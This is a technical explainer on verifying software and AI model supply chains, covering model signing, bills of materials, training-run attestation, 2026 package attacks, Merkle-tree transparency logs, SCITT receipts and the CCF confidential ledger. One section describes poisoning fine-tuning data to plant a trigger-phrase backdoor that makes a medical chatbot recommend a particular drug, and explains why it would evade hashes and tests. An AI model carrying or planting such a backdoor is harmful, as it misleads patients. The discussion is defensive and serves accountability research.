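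Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Nvidia's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected hashes, but users have to check the signatures separately. *Model Signature Verification*, also from Nvidia, tells them to install additional tools to do this.

### Bills of materials and the extent of adoption

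A bill of materials lists an artifact's components and their versions. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. The bill for the chatbot's container image might have 400 entries. When researchers find a flaw in a library, the provider can search every service's bill for that library instead of opening every image. The bill wouldn't show how the image was built.

Both formats now have fields for AI, such as the base model, the datasets and the training settings. Most published models come with much less formal documentation. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, this is usually a model card, which the creator writes by hand and nobody has to verify. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets and 32 per cent specified a licence. The public documentation for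 the 86 per cent that did not disclose their datasets lacks the information needed to complete a bill of materials.

Build records are fairly common among the packages that people use most but rare in the registries as a whole, so adoption figures depend heavily on which packages a study counts. In the four registries that Solarin and colleagues studied, between 2.0 and 6.6 per cent of packages had them. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports build records for 51.4 per cent of popular npm packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones. It includes only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many abandoned ones.

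### Recording a training run

Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is a prototype from Intel researchers that creates records during training. Suppose the chatbot's model provider cleans a dataset, fine-tunes an existing model on it (trains it further for a narrower purpose) and evaluates the result. Atlas is designed to run each of these steps inside a TEE. Before a step begins, Atlas hashes the inputs and compares the hashes with known good values. Afterwards it hashes the outputs and signs a record of the step with a key created in the TEE.

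Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace the evaluation back to the fine-tuning and then to the data cleaning. If somebody swaps the cleaned dataset before training, its hash won't match the recorded one and the check at the next step fails. Atlas keeps the records in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The tests used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards, and a search-ranking model with versions of about two billion parameters. Spoczynski and colleagues describe attestation of GPUs as a remaining difficulty and leave distributed training for later work. Companies train large models on thousands of GPUs, so the 8 per cent figure is not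 a good guide to how much Atlas would slow their training. Spoczynski and colleagues argue from the design that Atlas would detect tampering, but they report no attempts to attack it.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), from Ghent University and the research institute imec, describes a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. The platform doesn't use TEEs, and customers have to trust it. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface and can't run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. The bill also summarises a scan of the platform's software for known vulnerabilities.

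Producing the documents took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added 3 per cent to a training run of 13 seconds and less than 0.2 per cent to one of 231 seconds. The drawback is limited flexibility, because the prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images in TensorFlow, and could not train the chatbot.

Vandendriessche and colleagues write that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. This is believable for files altered after the platform has signed their hashes, since comparing hashes would reveal the change. For attacks on the training itself, the paper discusses types of threat and defences but gives no results for individual attacks. An attacker who escaped from the container or stole the platform's single signing key could produce false records that looked genuine. Atlas would make escaping from the container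 harder, but it relies on TEE hardware.

#### The origin of the data

Both systems hash the training data, which shows that the data haven't changed but not where they came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a company that trains a medical model on health records contributed by patients. A patient could edit her record before uploading it, or make one up. An oracle, here a program that fetches data from a website and proves their source, would let her send the record from the hospital's portal with proof that she hadn't changed it. The hospital wouldn't need to alter its website. The proof wouldn't show whether the doctor had entered the right diagnosis.

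Allen and colleagues also review zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show mathematically that a particular dataset and procedure produced particular weights, without revealing the data or the weights. With these proofs, a customer would not have to trust a TEE or a platform operator. So far they are prototypes, and the amount of computation needed to prove many training steps is a central research problem.

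### Two attacks and the records that would have exposed them

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many different AI models through one interface, and the chatbot's server could easily include it. In March 2026, attackers obtained a token for publishing the library after compromising the vulnerability scanner Trivy. They used the token to put two versions on PyPI that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. According to PyPI, people downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* gives the exposure as about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the registry and has published a timeline of the uploads, reports and blocking.

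The registry's login records would not have exposed the attack, because the token was valid. A bill of materials would have listed the malicious version like any other component, but it would have helped the chatbot's provider the next morning, when it needed to know which of its images contained version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8.

Comparing the LiteLLM package with its source code would have exposed the password stealer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that nobody had pushed malicious code to the repository's main branch, so a package rebuilt from that branch would have lacked the stealer. Somebody would have had to rebuild the package, compare the two and investigate the difference within two and a half hours.

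Build records could have worked faster if LiteLLM had already been using them. The attackers bypassed the project's normal release process, so their versions would have had no record from it. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule from pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. The test used reconstructions of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, including two on PyPI. The rule flagged none of the four malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, another package in the same attack, because neither project had published build records before. It flagged all eight malicious releases of the build tool nx and both of axios, because earlier releases of both packages had such evidence.

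The rule would be less effective against attackers who expected it. It checks whether evidence is present, and Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it by adding evidence. The rule also blocks legitimate software. In his tests, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one security fix by hand. Refusing every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, whatever their records contained. This is a strong argument for delay as a simple first defence, although it also holds up urgent fixes.

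The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, so checking for missing records or verifying the signer's identity would not have exposed them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers released all the packages in six minutes.

An independent rebuild should have given a different result, because the malicious code came from a poisoned cache, not from the recorded source commit. But mismatches are so common on npm that probably no one would have treated this one as an emergency.

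The same campaign reached Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models. The attackers uploaded version 2.4.6 of its official Python package to PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) notes that the source repository had no tag for that version. Requiring every package to have a signed statement about its source release, with a matching tag and commit, would have exposed this one immediately, without a rebuild. But an attacker who also controlled the repository could have created the tag.

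### Behaviour that training can hide

A model can have a perfect record of its origin and still be dangerous. Suppose the provider fine-tunes the chatbot on a million medical conversations, and somebody has slipped in a few hundred that create a backdoor, teaching it to recommend a particular drug whenever a question contains an unusual phrase. The provider hashes the dataset after those conversations were added, so every hash matches. The training runs in a TEE and all the signatures are valid. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor either, because the model answers normally when the phrase is absent.

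An auditor can search a program's source code for the phrase that triggers a backdoor, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody has a reliable method for finding a backdoor in them. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept that poisoned data in a valid format would pass through AIBoMGen, since it doesn't check the quality of the data or anyone's intentions. Arguably, the records might even do harm if customers assume that a signed model is safe.

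Records are still useful because they narrow down who could have planted the backdoor. Without them, it could have been anyone who handled the weights: the model provider, the site that hosted the download, the cloud operator or the application provider. If the provider signed a hash of the weights at the end of training and the deployed file still matches it, investigators can rule out everyone who handled the file later. If a training record lists the inputs by hash, they can then look at who supplied the data, the base model and the training code.

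Records also help to find other affected models. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite an investigation at Stanford University that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. A hash of the dataset would not have revealed the images, but once the investigators had found them, companies with proper training records could have looked up which of their models had used LAION-5B, and which version of it.

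Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect permanent records to act as a deterrent, but this effect is weaker for models than for code. Someone first has to notice the bad behaviour, and a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase may never be discovered. Investigators then have to work out which of a million conversations caused the behaviour.

The conversations can be examined only if they still exist, because a deleted dataset can't be recovered from its hash. But the provider of a health chatbot may have promised patients that it would delete their conversations.

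## How a tamper-evident log works and how to check a receipt

The build records and signatures for the health chatbot are useful only if nobody can remove or rewrite them without being noticed. An ordinary database doesn't guarantee this, because its administrator can edit any row. Readers could each keep a full copy of the log to check for changes, but for ten billion entries the hashes alone would fill 320 gigabytes. Most tamper-evident logs instead use a Merkle tree, which combines all the entries into a single 32-byte hash.

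### Building the tree

Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. Entry 5 is a signed statement in which the application provider approves container image 90ab… as version 4.2 of the chatbot. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines the root recursively. For a list D of n entries, starting with d₀, the Merkle tree hash (MTH) is:

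- no entries: MTH(D) = HASH(empty string)
- one entry: MTH(D) = HASH(0x00 ‖ d₀)
- more than one entry: MTH(D) = HASH(0x01 ‖ MTH(D[0:k]) ‖ MTH(D[k:n]))

The sign ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, and k is the largest power of two smaller than n. D[0:k] is the first k entries and D[k:n] is the rest. Eight entries split into four and four, and seven into four and three. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. Without them, an attacker could present two joined hashes as a log entry, and the root would still match.

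SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The hashes of the eight entries are 12, 45, 78, 32, 66, 38, 83 and 20.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 × 78 + 7 × 32 = 458 | 58 |
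| 4 and 5 | 3 × 66 + 7 × 38 = 464 | 64 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 20 = 389 | 89 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 58 = 559 | 59 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 × 64 + 7 × 89 = 815 | 15 |
| 0 to 7 (root) | 3 × 59 + 7 × 15 = 282 | 82 |

The log operator signs the root hash, 82, together with the number of entries. If somebody later edits entry 5 so that its hash becomes 39, the hashes above it change to 71, 36 and finally 29, and the signature on 82 is not valid for the new root. Editing any other entry also changes the root, because every entry feeds into it.

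### Proving that an entry is in the log

The patient's phone can check entry 5 without seeing the other seven. It needs three sibling hashes: 66 for entry 4, 89 for entries 6 and 7, and 59 for entries 0 to 3. The phone then computes the root:

1. It hashes entry 5 and gets 38.
2. Entry 4 is on the left, so it combines 66 and 38: 198 + 266 = 464, which gives 64.
3. Entries 6 and 7 are on the right, so it combines 64 and 89: 192 + 623 = 815, which gives 15.
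4. Entries 0 to 3 are on the left, so it combines 59 and 15: 177 + 105 = 282, which gives 82.

The result matches the signed root, so entry 5 is in the log. This list of siblings is an inclusion proof.

The two-digit hash is too weak for real use. A forger whose altered entry hashes to 39 could supply 97 as the first sibling instead of 66. Since 3 × 97 + 7 × 39 = 564, the phone would still compute 64 and then 82. With SHA-256, the forger would need roughly 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a sibling that works.

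Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Ten billion lies between 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) and 2³⁴ (about 17.2 billion), so the proof for a log with ten billion entries needs up to 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

An inclusion proof checks an entry against only one root. The log operator could edit an old entry, build a new tree and sign the new root, and every inclusion proof from the new tree would still verify. Anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the edit by asking for a consistency proof, which shows that the newer log begins with exactly the same entries as the older one.

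Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log had only six entries. Six entries split into four and two, so the root combined 59 (entries 0 to 3) with 64 (entries 4 and 5). That gives 177 + 448 = 625, which reduces to 25. The log now has eight entries and its root is 82, and the operator supplies the hashes 59, 64 and 89.

The auditor combines 59 and 64 to get 25, the old root. The auditor then combines 64 and 89 to get 15, and 59 and 15 to get 82, the new root. The same 59 and 64 go into both roots, so the first six entries haven't changed.

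If the operator had rewritten entry 2 so that its hash was 79 instead of 78, the new root would be 45. With a strong hash function, the operator could not find values that lead to both the old root and the new one. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one. For ten billion entries, that is 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes.

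### Following one statement through SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its architecture, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), extends the idea of a certificate log to statements about any artifact. The log doesn't have to interpret a statement's contents, so one log can hold bills of materials, test results and approvals.

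Entry 5 would pass through the system like this:

1. The application provider is the issuer. It writes that image 90ab… is approved as health-chat 4.2, adds a header with its own identity and the subject of the statement, and signs everything. The result is a signed statement.
2. The provider sends the statement to a transparency service, which maintains the log.
3. The service verifies the signature and checks that the issuer's certificate leads to an authority it accepts.
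4. The service applies its registration policy, the checks a statement must pass before entering the log.
5. The service adds the statement to the tree and then issues a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and a signature on the root.
6. The provider attaches the receipt to the statement and delivers both with the container image.
7. The patient's phone, the relying party, checks them before sending any medical questions.
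8. An auditor later replays the log and repeats the registration checks.

If a statement is too large or too sensitive to submit to the service in full, the provider can sign and submit a hash of it instead. An auditor then has to get the original from somewhere else to find out what the provider claimed.

The registration policy determines how much a receipt proves beyond the signature check. Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy that accepts every authenticated submission, and an operator can change the policy at any time. But the service must register each version of the policy in its own log and apply the latest one, so an operator who relaxes the rules for a favoured customer leaves a record. The service must also keep enough information for auditors to repeat the checks under the policy that applied when a statement arrived.

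Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues give examples of stricter policies. For a source code release, the service could check that it comes from the project's main branch, that its version number follows on from earlier releases, and that the repository requires two-factor authentication. For a build record, the service could require a trusted build service and registered statements for all the inputs.

A policy like this would probably have kept the malicious Mistral package out of the log, because there was no matching source release. But a policy that checked only build records would have let in the TanStack packages, because their build records were valid.

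Complicated checks also make the service harder to trust, because every added program may contain errors. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore want the service to check signatures and simple rules, and to leave larger jobs such as builds to separate TEEs.

### Checking the receipt offline

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), defines the format for receipts. COSE is a compact binary format for signed messages. The receipt for entry 5 would contain the type of tree, the tree size (8), the position (5), the three sibling hashes and the signature. With SHA-256, the sibling hashes take up 96 bytes, and the signature adds 64 bytes with the algorithm used in the standard's examples.

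Proofs can be shorter when a tree isn't full. In one of the standard's examples, a single hash proves that the last entry is in a nine-entry log. The tree splits the nine entries into eight and one, so the last entry's only sibling is the combined hash of the other eight.

The phone needs the log's public key in advance, and it should accept receipts only from the log assigned to this service. It can then check the receipt without contacting anyone. It computes a root by applying the inclusion proof to the bytes of the signed statement, then checks the log's signature against that root.

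The standard recommends leaving the root out of the receipt so that the phone has to compute it. If the root were included, badly written software might verify the signature on it without checking that the statement leads to the same root. A valid receipt for one program would then pass as a receipt for another.

A relying party may check only the receipt and trust the transparency service to have verified the issuer's signature. Checking the issuer's signature too requires one more signature verification, but it is worthwhile because it would expose a service that had registered a forged statement. In either case, the relying party still has to compare the hash in the statement with the hash of the image that the server is running.

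Some hardware can verify only an ordinary signature when it starts. For such devices, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest a separate service that checks the receipt and then signs the firmware. This is practical, but it brings back the risk that someone could steal the signing key and use it to approve any firmware.

Receipts can also reveal more than the issuer intended. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of security breaches, where the tree size in a new receipt would show how many breaches there had been before.

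#### The state of the standards

As of early December 2026, the architecture and the receipt format are both Proposed Standards, the IETF's first level for approved standards. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines the interface, which consists of the web requests, responses and error messages that a transparency service needs to work with other companies' software. The working group's page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists the interface document as still in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication.

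The IETF's steering group is scheduled to consider a receipt format for logs built on Microsoft's CCF software on 17 December. Another format, for a Merkle tree variant called a Merkle mountain range, became a working-group draft in November.

The same page lists 39 related documents, about half of them on AI models or agents. They include proposals for recording what AI agents do, and one for linking the release of model weights to the machines that run them. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the list is evidence of interest but very weak evidence of adoption.

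### Genuine receipts for outdated software

A receipt proves that a statement entered the log, and it remains valid after the software becomes dangerous to use. Suppose the application provider registers version 4.2 on 1 March. Somebody then discovers a memory error that can show one patient's questions to another, and the provider registers a repaired version, 4.3, on 12 March.

A malicious cloud operator could keep starting version 4.2. The image, the provider's signature and the receipt are all genuine, so a phone that checks nothing else will accept them. This is a rollback attack, in which an attacker presents an old, once valid version of software or of a log as the current one.

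Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe two defences. One is for the provider to put an expiry date in each statement, which it can renew while the software is still safe. If statements last 30 days, the one for version 4.2 expires on 31 March, 19 days after the repair. A shorter period would shorten that delay, but the provider would have to use its signing key more often, and a missed renewal would block a service whose software is still safe.

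Alternatively, the log can issue a new receipt every day. Each receipt proves that the provider registered the statement on 1 March and that no newer statement had replaced it when the log produced the receipt. The cloud operator fetches the receipt and passes it to the phones. A phone that rejects receipts more than a day old will stop accepting version 4.2 by 13 March. If the operator refused to fetch new receipts, the phones would stop connecting, which would cause an outage but not a leak.

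Daily receipts are the better choice for a service like the chatbot if the log is reliably available. They should take little computation. The prototype of Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues produced 5,100 receipts per second on each processor thread, so one thread could renew about 440 million a day. However, the one-day limit starts when the provider registers the repaired version. If the provider had known about the error since 5 March, daily receipts would not help patients in the week before the repair.

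A phone also has to trust the log more than it does for an ordinary inclusion proof. The tree lists entries in the order they arrived, so confirming that nothing has replaced entry 5 requires examining every later entry. The phone relies on the log to do this correctly, unless the log uses a different data structure that can prove an entry's absence.

The receipt standard by Steele and colleagues defines inclusion and consistency proofs for this kind of tree, but no proof that a statement is the latest. It leaves the details of expiry dates and revocation to other documents. For now, two logs could offer daily receipts in different formats that the same phone can't both read.

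### Two versions of the same log

In a split view, a log operator shows different versions of the log to different readers. Suppose the honest ninth entry, number 8, is version 4.3, with the hash 40. The new root is 26, the last two digits of 3 × 82 + 7 × 40 = 526. An authority then forces the application provider to sign a spying version, with the hash 73, and the log operator to put it in a separate tree for one patient. That tree's root is 57, the last two digits of 3 × 82 + 7 × 73 = 757. The operator signs both roots.

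The patient's phone receives a correct inclusion proof for root 57, and the auditor receives a correct one for root 26. Both can also get a correct consistency proof from the earlier root, 82, because the two trees have the same first eight entries. Neither can detect the deception alone.

The log operator could also roll back the log by showing the eight-entry tree after registering version 4.3. The signature on 82 would still be genuine. A phone that had already seen the nine-entry tree would detect that the log had shrunk, but a newly installed app would have no earlier tree to compare it with.

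Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing methods by showing inconsistent views, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Birkholz and colleagues require SCITT logs to have a single history. They leave the method to the log's builders, and mention trusted hardware and consensus protocols as possibilities.

#### Comparing notes

If the patient's phone and the auditor compare roots, they will find two different ones, 26 and 57, for the same nine entries. The log operator's signatures on both roots are evidence against it that anyone can verify. If the phone and the auditor have seen trees of different sizes, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two trees, which it won't be able to supply.

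This takes very little data but is difficult to organise. The phone needs to reach other readers over a connection the attacker can't block, and an authority that can coerce two companies may also control the patient's network. Reporting every root could also reveal which services the patient uses.

#### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks and countersigns the state of a log. It remembers the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next. An honest witness never signs two different roots for the same number of entries. The phone can then require a minimum number of countersignatures instead of contacting other readers.

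The minimum number of signatures has to be fairly high. Suppose there are five witnesses and the phone requires three signatures. The log operator shows one root to two honest witnesses and a different root to two others. If the fifth witness is dishonest and signs both, each root gets the three signatures it needs. If the phone requires four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. But phones then can't accept new roots when two witnesses are offline.

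To prevent rollback, the witnesses also have to date their signatures, and the phone has to reject old ones. Even then, witnesses only ensure that everyone sees the same log. They would countersign a log containing the spying version if everyone could see it there. A confidential ledger instead addresses split views by running the log in TEEs that keep the signing key from the operator.

A consistency check can fail without fraud. If someone steals a SCITT log's signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to return the log to its state before the theft and continue with a new key. To anyone who holds a root from after that state, this looks the same as deleting entries. The operator therefore has to announce the theft clearly, and the log's readers have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

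### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence that public logs can work on a large scale. When a browser connects to a hospital's website, it relies on a certificate from one of many certification authorities. Any of them could issue a false certificate for the hospital, by mistake or after a break-in, and whoever obtained it could impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, so the hospital can look for any it didn't request.

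A certificate log can return a signed timestamp before it adds the certificate to its tree. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate later. This avoids delays, but somebody has to check afterward that the log added it. A SCITT service, by contrast, must register the statement before it releases the receipt.

Google reported in September 2015 that it had used the logs to find a google.com certificate it had never requested. The issuer was Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest certification authorities. According to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, the logs had recorded more than 10 billion certificates by 2023, and browser makers had removed some authorities from their lists for breaking the rules. The logs' effect depended on browser makers being willing to act on the evidence.

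Browser makers also protect users against a single dishonest log. Their policies often require timestamps from two or more logs, according to an IETF draft on a newer kind of certificate. SCITT likewise lets an issuer register a statement with several services and attach all the receipts. If the patient's phone requires two receipts, an attacker who wants to hide the spying version has to corrupt both logs.

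The comparison with AI software is only partly encouraging. A hospital can easily recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it has requested. But the hash of a new chatbot version reveals as little to outsiders as the hash of the ASUS backdoor would have. An auditor may need the source code and several weeks to judge the software, and the company that registered the entry may be the one at fault.

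Birkholz and colleagues write, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." The standard leaves it to others to deal with legal liability and damage to an issuer's reputation.

Issuers can also refuse to register some of their statements, so Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. On the web, browser makers can enforce this rule against certification authorities because the two are usually different companies. But the chatbot's application provider probably also writes the app on the patient's phone, so it could leave out the check.

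## Keeping the ledger inside confidential hardware

Witnesses can catch a log operator that signs two versions of a log, but somebody has to recruit them and keep them online. A confidential ledger makes the second signature hard to obtain. The signing key stays inside TEEs, with the code that checks statements and orders them. The operator can switch the machines off, but it can't read the key, and any change to the code changes the measurement. The operator would have to find a flaw in the approved code or break the hardware to get signatures on both 26 and 57 as roots of the nine-entry log.

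The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Microsoft, is the best-documented system of this kind. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that separates running a ledger from governing it. Operators run the machines, called nodes, while members of the consortium vote on the rules. Users add and read entries. For the health chatbot's log, the cloud operator might run three nodes, and the five members might be the application provider, the model provider, a hospital group, a patients' association and the cloud operator.

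The design treats operators, their hypervisors and their disks as hostile. It assumes that the TEEs work, that the code inside them is correct, and that operators don't deliberately attack the service's availability.

### How an entry becomes final

CCF keeps a copy of the ledger on every node so that the service survives a crash. One node, the primary, orders the entries, and the others, the backups, copy them. Decisions need a majority of nodes, so three nodes can tolerate one crash and five can tolerate two.

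Suppose the application provider registers its approval of version 4.3:

1. The provider's encrypted connection ends inside the primary's TEE, so the operator can't read or alter the statement on its way in.
2. Code in the TEE verifies the signature and applies the registration policy.
3. The primary adds the statement to its own copy of the ledger as entry 2.118 and replies at once. The 118 is the entry's position. The 2 is the view, a counter that goes up when the nodes try to elect a new primary.
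4. The primary sends the entry to the two backups.
5. Shortly afterwards, the primary adds a signature transaction, an entry with a signed Merkle root covering everything before it. In this example, it is entry 2.120.
6. When one of the backups has stored 2.120 as well, two of the three nodes have it. All entries up to 2.120 are now committed, and the provider can request a receipt.

The reply in step 3 comes before the entry is committed, so the entry can still be lost. If the primary crashes before either backup has copied 2.118, the backups elect a new primary and position 118 goes to a different entry, 3.118. CCF then reports 2.118 as invalid, and the provider must resubmit the statement. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions*, one node may report an entry as pending while another already reports it as committed, but no node will report a committed entry as invalid.

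The Confidential Consortium Framework can reply to a request before its backups have caught up. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) traces this design to the first SGX processors, which gave TEEs only 128 megabytes of memory. Holding every reply until the backups caught up could have used too much of it.

A committed entry survives the loss of the primary because any two majorities overlap. Two of the three nodes have stored 2.120, and a new primary needs two votes, so at least one voter has it. That node won't vote for a candidate whose latest signature transaction is older than its own.

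Running an ordinary consensus protocol inside TEEs would not be enough, because the disks are outside the TEEs. Suppose nodes A and B have stored the approval of version 4.3 and node C hasn't. The operator restarts B with last week's files. If B carried on from those files, it could vote for C as leader, and the approval would be lost. A restarted CCF node therefore has to join as a new node with a new identity and catch up with the current ledger, rather than resume from its disk.

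### The three parts of a CCF leaf

The Merkle tree described earlier starts with a hash of each statement. A CCF tree starts with a hash of three values, called a leaf, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, define as follows:

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal transaction hash | Hash of the complete ledger entry, including CCF's internal details | Lets an auditor check more than the receipt reveals |
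| Internal evidence | The entry's ID and a value that stays secret until the entry is committed | Prevents receipts for entries that the nodes later drop |
| Data hash | Hash of the signed statement | Connects the receipt to the statement |

In CCF, the leaf hash is HASH(internal transaction hash ‖ HASH(internal evidence) ‖ data hash). Its input is always 96 bytes, while the input to an interior node's hash is 64 bytes. This difference in length prevents anyone from presenting a leaf as an interior node or vice versa, so CCF doesn't need the 0x00 and 0x01 prefixes that certificate logs use to distinguish them.

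The internal evidence is needed because nodes save memory by writing entries to disk before they are committed. If the primary writes 2.118 and 2.120 to disk and then crashes, the operator has the entry and a genuine signature on a root that covers it, but the remaining nodes may never have received either. Without the evidence, the operator could assemble a valid receipt for a statement that isn't in the ledger.

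The nodes compute the secret value from a key that the operator doesn't have, and include the value's hash in the leaf. They reveal the value only in a receipt for a committed entry. The patient's phone has to hash the value to compute the root, so it can't verify a receipt that omits it. The phone doesn't otherwise need to interpret the first two parts of the leaf.

### Private entries and public votes

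CCF stores data in public or private tables. Nodes write public table changes to disk as plain text, but first encrypt private table changes with the ledger secret, a key that the nodes share inside their TEEs. The chatbot's log could make software approvals public but keep an unfinished security review private. The operator would still see when entries arrive and roughly how large they are.

Votes, members' certificates and the list of approved code are always public, so outsiders can check them without a key. Private entries are harder to audit because the auditor needs permission to decrypt them.

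The consortium's rules are in a program called the constitution. A member signs a proposal, other members sign their votes, and the constitution determines whether the proposal passes. The default constitution requires votes from more than half of the members, or three of the five in the chatbot's consortium. If an authority ordered the cloud operator to install log software that skipped the registration checks, the operator would need votes from two other members, and the public record would show the proposal. A consortium can also write different rules. For example, it could let the operator replace broken machines without a vote but require a vote on new software.

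This protection depends on who the members are. If all five work for the same company, the votes leave a record but don't restrain the company. A majority can also replace the constitution, perhaps with one that requires only a single vote. The ledger shows which keys signed the votes, but a relying party has to find out who holds those keys.

### Admitting nodes and updating the code

A new node receives the service's private key and the ledger secret only after the existing nodes have checked its attestation report. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the checks for AMD processors. The report includes a measurement of the small virtual machine that runs the containers, and a hash of the policy on what the containers may do. CCF compares the policy hash with a list in the ledger, and members can vote to change that list. Since version 6.0, CCF can also reject processors whose firmware is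 older than a minimum version, according to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*.

On Azure, the ledger can accept virtual machine measurements signed by a designated issuer. This makes updates easier, but whoever holds the issuer's key can approve new code for that part of the TCB without the members voting on that code. Microsoft supplies the virtual machine, so the members are trusting their cloud operator here.

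The first node in a new service has no existing nodes to check it, and it fills the lists with its own values. A careful relying party would compare these with reference values from another source.

Replacing the software also means replacing the nodes. In Microsoft's *Code Upgrade*, a service with three nodes goes through these stages:

| Stage | Nodes | Majority | Crashes it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
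| Before the update | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three new nodes have joined | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One old node has left | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two old nodes have left | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All the old nodes have left | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The members approve the new code before the new nodes join, and withdraw approval of the old code at the end. If they forgot the last step, a node running the old code could still pass the code check, even though it has the flaws that the update fixed. Users can read throughout the update, but writing pauses for a few seconds when the primary changes.

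An error in CCF 6.0.0 and 6.0.1 could make new nodes crash while they shared a service with nodes running older versions. Microsoft warned that some operators might need disaster recovery to repair the service, and told others to upgrade directly to 6.0.2.

### Recovery after most nodes fail

If two of the three nodes fail permanently, the third can't commit anything. The operator then has to start a new service from the surviving ledger files. In an example from Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery*, the last signed entry is number 243 in one copy and 203 in another, so the operator uses the first copy. Even the longest surviving copy may lack committed entries if every node that had them is gone.

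The recovered service has a new key and certificate, which users need to check new receipts. The change is meant to warn them that entries may be missing. An operator could also deliberately recover from a shorter copy of the ledger, so users should check that the new ledger contains the entries for which they have receipts.

Before the service reopens, the members vote on a proposal that contains the old and new certificates. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* explains that this ties their approval to one particular recovery. The members also have to unlock the private entries. CCF encrypts the ledger secret with a second key and splits that key into shares for the members.

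Suppose the chatbot's consortium has five shares, any three of which restore the key. Two shares reveal nothing about it. If three members lose their shares before a disaster, nobody can recover the private entries. But three members who pool their shares and have a copy of the ledger can read all the private entries without using a TEE. Requiring four shares would make this harder, but losing two would then prevent recovery.

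Microsoft also has experimental ways to recover without waiting for the members. In one, an AMD processor recreates a key that depends on the processor, its firmware version and the code it is running. In another, the nodes compare their ledgers and restart the service from the most complete one. But if some nodes can't reach the others before a time limit, two versions of the service may start, creating a split view even if no operator is dishonest.

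### Testing the consensus protocol

CCF's protocol began as a version of Raft, a widely used consensus protocol, but its developers changed it so much that they could no longer rely on proofs about Raft. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues therefore described CCF's protocol in TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying computer systems. A program called a model checker then checked possible sequences of messages and crashes for violations of rules, such as the rule that nodes never remove a committed entry.

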